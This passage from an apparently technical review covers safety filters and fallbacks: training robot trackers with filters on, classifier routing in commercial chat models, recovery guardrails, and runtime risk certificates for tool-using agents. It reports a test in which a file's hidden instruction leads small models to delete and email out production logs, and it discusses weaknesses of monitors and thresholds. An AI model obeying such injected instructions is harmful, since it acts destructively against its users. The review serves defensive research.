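- **Information.** The tracker does not know where the obstacle is. A ball just left of the hand's path and one just right of it look the same until the first correction.

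Their method, CoFiT, continues the training with the filter on and gives the tracker a short description of the nearest limit. Near the current state, the filter's condition has the form

v · a + β ≥ 0,

where a is the tracker's command, v points towards safer commands, and β is the room left when the command is zero. The tracker receives v and β, the distance to the limit and the speed of approach. It also sees its last correction and ten earlier steps of this information. The filter has already calculated the description of the limit, so the extra cost is small.

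CoFiT also penalises large corrections, proposals that break the condition, and any relaxation of the limit by the filter. The first two penalties come from CBF-RL, an earlier method that also filters commands during training.

The team compared five kinds of further training in simulated household scenes, with three seeds each. The filter was on in every test. Violation time is the share of steps in which the robot's body was past a limit.

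| Further training | TWIST2: violation time | TWIST2: tracking error | SONIC: violation time | SONIC: tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 23.8% | 4.1 cm | 20.5% | 7.1 cm |
| Filter only | 19.3% | 3.8 cm | 14.2% | 12.6 cm |
| Filter and penalties | 15.5% | 5.5 cm | 13.4% | 13.6 cm |
| Filter and limit information | 5.0% | 3.5 cm | 12.4% | 12.5 cm |
| CoFiT (all of these) | 1.7% | 4.3 cm | 11.3% | 13.1 cm |

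On TWIST2, giving the tracker information about the limit cut violation time by 74% compared with filter-only training, while penalties cut it by 20%. The information also reduced the average correction by 45%, although the reward did not penalise corrections. Overrides probably disturbed the robot's movement enough to lower its ordinary reward, so a tracker with this information could increase its reward by avoiding them. Penalties were also more effective when the tracker had the information, because it could then learn how to avoid them.

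The tracker needed both v and β. In a simpler test with spheres, either one alone was no better than no information. The two together worked better than the exact positions of all the obstacles, probably because they directly specify which commands are allowed.

SONIC improved much less. CoFiT reduced SONIC's violation time by only 21% compared with filter-only training, and tracking error was almost twice as large as after training without the filter. Most of that increase in error had already appeared with the filter alone. Mohnot and colleagues suspect that SONIC did worse because it does not receive its position in the room, but they did not test this. SONIC also had 2,500 training updates, compared with 6,500 for TWIST2, which may have limited its improvement.

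The team then had a real Unitree G1 robot reach towards a basketball ten times with each version. The planned movement led into the protected zone around the ball, and the filter was on throughout.

| | TWIST2: no filter in training | TWIST2: CoFiT | SONIC: no filter in training | SONIC: CoFiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation time | 46.9% | 8.1% | 7.6% | 5.2% |
| Tracking error | 9.4 cm | 7.6 cm | 5.5 cm | 12.2 cm |
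| Emergency stops | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Operators stopped five of the TWIST2 baseline trials because the robot was thrashing violently. The filter was meant to protect the robot, but it contributed to the danger because the policy had not been trained with it. The hardware test has no filter-only version, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the information and the penalties.

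These experiments provide some evidence about indifference but little about dependence, because the filter was never off. Filter-only training left large corrections, as expected when several proposals lead to the same executed command. The results with limit information show that a policy can learn to make proposals that need smaller corrections, even without a penalty, if it can predict the corrections and they make its task harder.

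### The best-supported remedy

Training with the filter and a penalty for corrections is the best-supported remedy for dependence on the filter. It reduced or removed dependence on most of the filters in the docking experiments. On the drone, a large enough penalty made the average score the same with and without the filter. The penalty must be large relative to the task reward. A penalty of 0.001 points was too small in two-dimensional docking, and so was α = 1 on the drone. No value suits every machine, so a designer has to raise the penalty step by step and test each policy in simulation with the filter off.

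Training without the filter, but with a penalty for violations, also produced docking agents that did not need it. However, the drone trained this way broke its limits in at least two thirds of its training steps, so the method is suitable only for simulation.

If the filter will always stay on, the size and number of overrides matter more than dependence. Information about the limit had the largest effect on them, but the evidence comes from one study of two trackers, and only one tracker improved greatly. Many filters already compute this information, so adding it takes little extra work.

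None of these methods makes it safe to remove the filter. Even at α = 100, where the drone scored the same with and without the filter, it broke its limits when the filter was off.

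## Fallbacks in language-model systems

Companies that run language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, also pair a capable policy, usually the newest model, with a fallback. *Classifiers*, smaller programs that sort text into categories, check each request. If a classifier flags one, the service refuses it or passes it to another model. In some experimental systems, the fallback instead takes an action that leads back to safety.

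The arrangement resembles Simplex, where the fallback is trusted because it is simple enough to verify. But nobody has verified the older language model that takes over from a newer one. Its developer accepts it mainly because it is less able to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

### How services hand over a conversation

In September 2025, OpenAI was testing a router in ChatGPT that moved sensitive or emotional messages to a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering) or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such topics. The blogger Simon Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who said that routing happened message by message and that each switch was temporary. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) names signs of acute distress as a trigger. This fallback was better suited to the conversation and not necessarily weaker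 than the usual model. OpenAI began retiring GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the router's original set of models is out of date.

OpenAI's safety report on the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex describes sending some high-risk cybersecurity requests to a less capable model, rather than a more capable one, and recording strikes against accounts. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that flagged requests went to GPT-5.2 and that repeated flags could move the whole account there.

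Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describe a fallback in which an older model answers a flagged request and stays selected for the rest of the conversation. The classifiers that flag requests check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can cause a switch. Users can turn automatic switching off, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation.

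| Service | Trigger | What takes over | Duration | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, autumn 2025 | Sensitive or emotional topics | A reasoning model or GPT-5 | One message | Automatic |
| Codex, spring 2026 | Suspicious cybersecurity activity | GPT-5.2 | One request, or all requests after repeated flags | Automatic for one request; for an account, through an access programme or by waiting |
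| Claude Opus 5.5 | Risky requests in cybersecurity, biology or the development of frontier models | Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for the rest | Rest of the conversation | The user selects Opus 5.5 again |

Some safeguards delay or refuse a request instead of handing over control. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI runs an extra check that can delay the answer, and may offer an optional retry on a less capable model. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes how requests to its specialised cybersecurity models return an error once suspicious activity passes a threshold, and how a user or a whole organisation can temporarily lose access.

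### One message or the whole conversation

Per-message routing acts like a single threshold, and conversation-long routing acts like a dwell time for the fallback. Suppose a conversation has 20 harmless messages, and the classifier has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each one, independently of the others.

| Rule | Messages answered by the fallback | Switches between models |
|---|---|---|
| Per message | 1.0 on average | 1.9 on average |
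| Rest of the conversation | 7.8 on average | 0.6 on average, never more than one |

The hold prevents repeated switching but makes each false alarm much more disruptive, and a broad classifier causes more false alarms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that the company started with a very broad biology classifier so that it could release the model before refining the safeguard.

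Benchmark results give a rough idea of how much a fallback lowers performance. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself on Agents' Last Exam, while the tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 had a pass rate of 17.6%. The combined rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. Differences between the tasks may explain some of the gap, since Opus 4.8 alone passed 15.8% of the whole test.

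Unlike a dwell time, which expires by itself, Anthropic's hold lasts until the user switches back or starts a new conversation. Waiting would not help, because the flagged text stays in the conversation. Anthropic warns that the same safeguard may trigger again after the user switches back and suggests editing the message first. Similarly, the five-second wait in the 737 MAX did not help because the faulty sensor still gave the same reading.

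OpenAI's extra checks on an account are closer to a true dwell time. They are temporary, but new risky activity can extend them. A security researcher whose ordinary work keeps raising flags could remain under these checks indefinitely.

When a system switches models in the middle of an answer, material left over from the first model can also cause problems. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that the fallback can continue from the text already written. Programmers who handle the switch themselves must remove the first model's private reasoning and any half-finished tool call, because either can break the next request. The new model therefore receives the partial answer but not the reasoning behind it. If several agents work in one session, only the blocked agent switches models.

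### Steering an agent back to safety

A refusal is a poor fallback for a system that keeps moving. If a language model is steering a car towards an obstacle, refusing to answer leaves the car on course to crash. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) therefore train a guardrail that replaces a dangerous action with a recovery action.

The method gives each state a safety margin ℓ, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a shopping budget. A negative margin means failure. Like the filter in the racing simulator, the guardrail learns the smallest margin ahead, Q(z, a), where z summarises the text the agent has seen and a is its action. Training moves the estimate towards

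(1 − γ)·ℓ(s′) + γ·min{ℓ(s′), max Q(z′, a′)},

where s′ and z′ describe the next state and γ is 0.99. Without this discount, repeated updates might not converge. The guardrail accepts a proposal if its value is positive and otherwise takes the action with the highest value. This is a hard switch with one threshold.

Pandya and colleagues built the guardrail from a small language model with about a billion parameters. In the main test, it steered a simulated car around two obstacles at constant speed, using only a written description of the scene.

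| System steering the car | Reached the goal | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail with exact position data | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Guardrail with text only | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Same small model, trained on another model's verdicts on single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no special training | 39.5% | 59.4% |

The guardrail's training objective included reaching the goal, which partly explains its success. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models. The guardrail was also overconfident, flagging only 56% of the proposals from which it would have failed to recover.

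The team then used the same guardrail, without retraining, to protect three other language models. It raised the success rate more than a guardrail that only stopped the agent. The stopping guardrail had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it intervened. Giving it a recovery policy hardly helped, because it checked only whether the next action would cause a crash. By the time it intervened, the simulated car could already be unable to avoid a crash, like the car 24 metres from the wall.

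In a shopping test, the agent could remove up to five items to bring a cart below $50. The guardrail succeeded with 7 of 8 starting carts and the untrained small model succeeded with 5 of 8, but there were too few trials to draw a firm conclusion.

In a third test, the guardrail gave spoken-style advice to a simulated driver, played by another language model. The guardrail was given the correct steering action and only had to phrase it persuasively. It intervened in 62.1% of steps. The success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, and failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. About 10% of runs ended with neither success nor failure, compared with 0.4% before. The car could not stop, so in these runs it was probably still circling or weaving when time ran out. That would be the same loss of progress that safety filters cause in machines. With a driver who listened only to urgent advice, success rose from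 26.4% to 41.6%.

### A filter with a calculated risk limit

Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) calculates one for agents that act through tool calls, such as commands to read or delete a file.

1. Engineers describe the situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent may write files and whether it has received confirmation.
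2. A program counts in past logs how often each type of call led from one combination of facts to another.
3. It calculates the highest risk of irreversible harm within k calls, allowing for every set of probabilities that the logs cannot rule out.
4. It forbids calls until the risk from the starting state is below a chosen limit.

The calculation in step 3 is

V_k(s) = max over permitted calls and plausible probabilities of (average V_{k−1} of the next state),

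where V is 1 after irreversible harm and 0 after a safe halt. The filter always permits a halt, which hands control to a person. Because the maximum covers every permitted call, the limit holds for any language model behind the filter.

The range of plausible probabilities narrows with more data. Suppose there are 100 combinations of state and call, each with two possible results. At 95% confidence, 4,000 observations of each combination leave an uncertainty of about 3 percentage points, and 400 leave about 10. If a combination appears too rarely in the logs, the method assumes the worst possible result, so it can block a dangerous call that has never been made. In the same test, a simpler filter that treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities calculated zero risk, but a worst-case agent caused harm every time.

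Baheri and Wei tested the filter on a simulated file system, running each of their small Qwen2.5 models 150 times. In 39 of the runs, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. The filter blocked forbidden calls and asked the model again, but halted the run when it blocked a fourth call in a row. The table shows results for the models at their most predictable setting.

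| Model size | Unsafe runs, filter off | Unsafe runs, filter on | Success, filter off | Success, filter on | Blocked proposals per 100 executed calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 42.0 |
| 3 billion | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% | 43.4 |
| 7 billion | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% | 6.5 |

The middle model succeeded more often with the filter because, after a refusal, it went back for the confirmation it had skipped. A blocked call does not change the file system, so the same call stays forbidden. Trying again helps only if the model responds to the refusal, which is recorded in its transcript. The vehicle at the wall had no record of earlier refusals and repeated its command forever. The smallest model also made no progress, but its runs always ended in a safe halt.

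*LEANGUARD* (2026) corrects a blocked tool call instead of asking for a new one. It searches for an edit that keeps the user's intention and uses the proof checker Lean to show that the edited call obeys the rules. This resembles a barrier filter, which makes the smallest permitted correction, although there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two tool calls.

Attempts at recovery can also do harm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes evidence that the same intervention rescues some runs and disrupts others. It also warns against blind retries. If an agent sends a payment and receives no clear reply, it may pay twice if it tries again.

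### Which tools carry over

Separate thresholds are easy to add wherever a monitor produces a score. The *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) raises its first alert when an agent's score falls to 85 and clears it at 88. The next level uses 70 and 73, and a score below 50 stops the agent until a person approves its return. By the rule from the vehicle example, a three-point gap tolerates only errors of less than 1.5 points either way. The framework also requires several bad scores in a row before it raises the alert level. This prevents false alarms but delays the takeover, which is more dangerous than delaying the return to the agent.

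*Eureka* (2026) uses two thresholds to choose between a general agent system and a specialised one, and derives a limit on the number of switches. It estimates cost rather than danger. Setting the thresholds far enough apart requires a known limit on the estimation error, which nobody has for a safety classifier. A small change in wording may change the classifier's score a great deal. The same harmless text may also cause the same false alarm every time, so averaging repeated scores would not remove the error.

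Minimum hold times also work in language-model systems, as long as they apply only to the fallback and the fallback is acceptable for the whole period. For example, a refusal may be acceptable in a chat but disastrous in a moving car.

Counting switches requires only good records. Bricken and colleagues explain that Anthropic's API records which model answered each turn. A program that counts switches has to check that record, because later turns that go straight to the fallback carry no switch marker. Hidden interventions would make this count unreliable. Willison reports that Anthropic had planned to limit Fable 5's help with frontier-model development without telling users, then apologised and replaced the plan with a visible fallback.

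Published measurements of repeated switching are scarce. The companies' documents describe the rules but not how often conversations switch back and forth. Pandya and colleagues report the share of steps with an intervention, and Baheri and Wei report blocked calls, but neither figure distinguishes one long override from many short ones.

Baheri and Wei's results show that models can also be tested with the filter off. None of their models had trained with the filter, so the test measures how much the models needed it, not whether they had learned to rely on it. Pandya and colleagues also added their guardrail after training. A test for learned reliance would have to train one copy of a model with the filter and another without it, then compare them with the filter off.

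Lyapunov functions have no clear basis in conversations, which have no obvious resting point or known equations of motion. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) does use them, with dwell times, but for an AI agent that chooses among controllers for a physical system. Eslami and Yu warn that adjusting a controller and switching between controllers may each be stable alone but not together. They set the term for ambiguous language in their equations to zero, so their theory does not cover misunderstandings in the conversation.

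Language-model systems also lack a known safe set. Pandya and colleagues learn an approximation of one from simulated failures, which requires a simulator that can detect harm. *BarrierSteer* (2026) also uses learned barriers, but learning a barrier does not by itself prove that every state inside it is safe.

Baheri and Wei come closest to a known safe set, but their guarantee assumes that the chosen facts include everything that affects what happens next. They test this by checking whether earlier events still help predict the result of a call. When they left out the fact about confirmation, the test detected a problem in 4 of the 7 combinations it could check. With all the facts included, it found none, but it could still miss an omitted fact that depended on older events or on situations absent from the logs.
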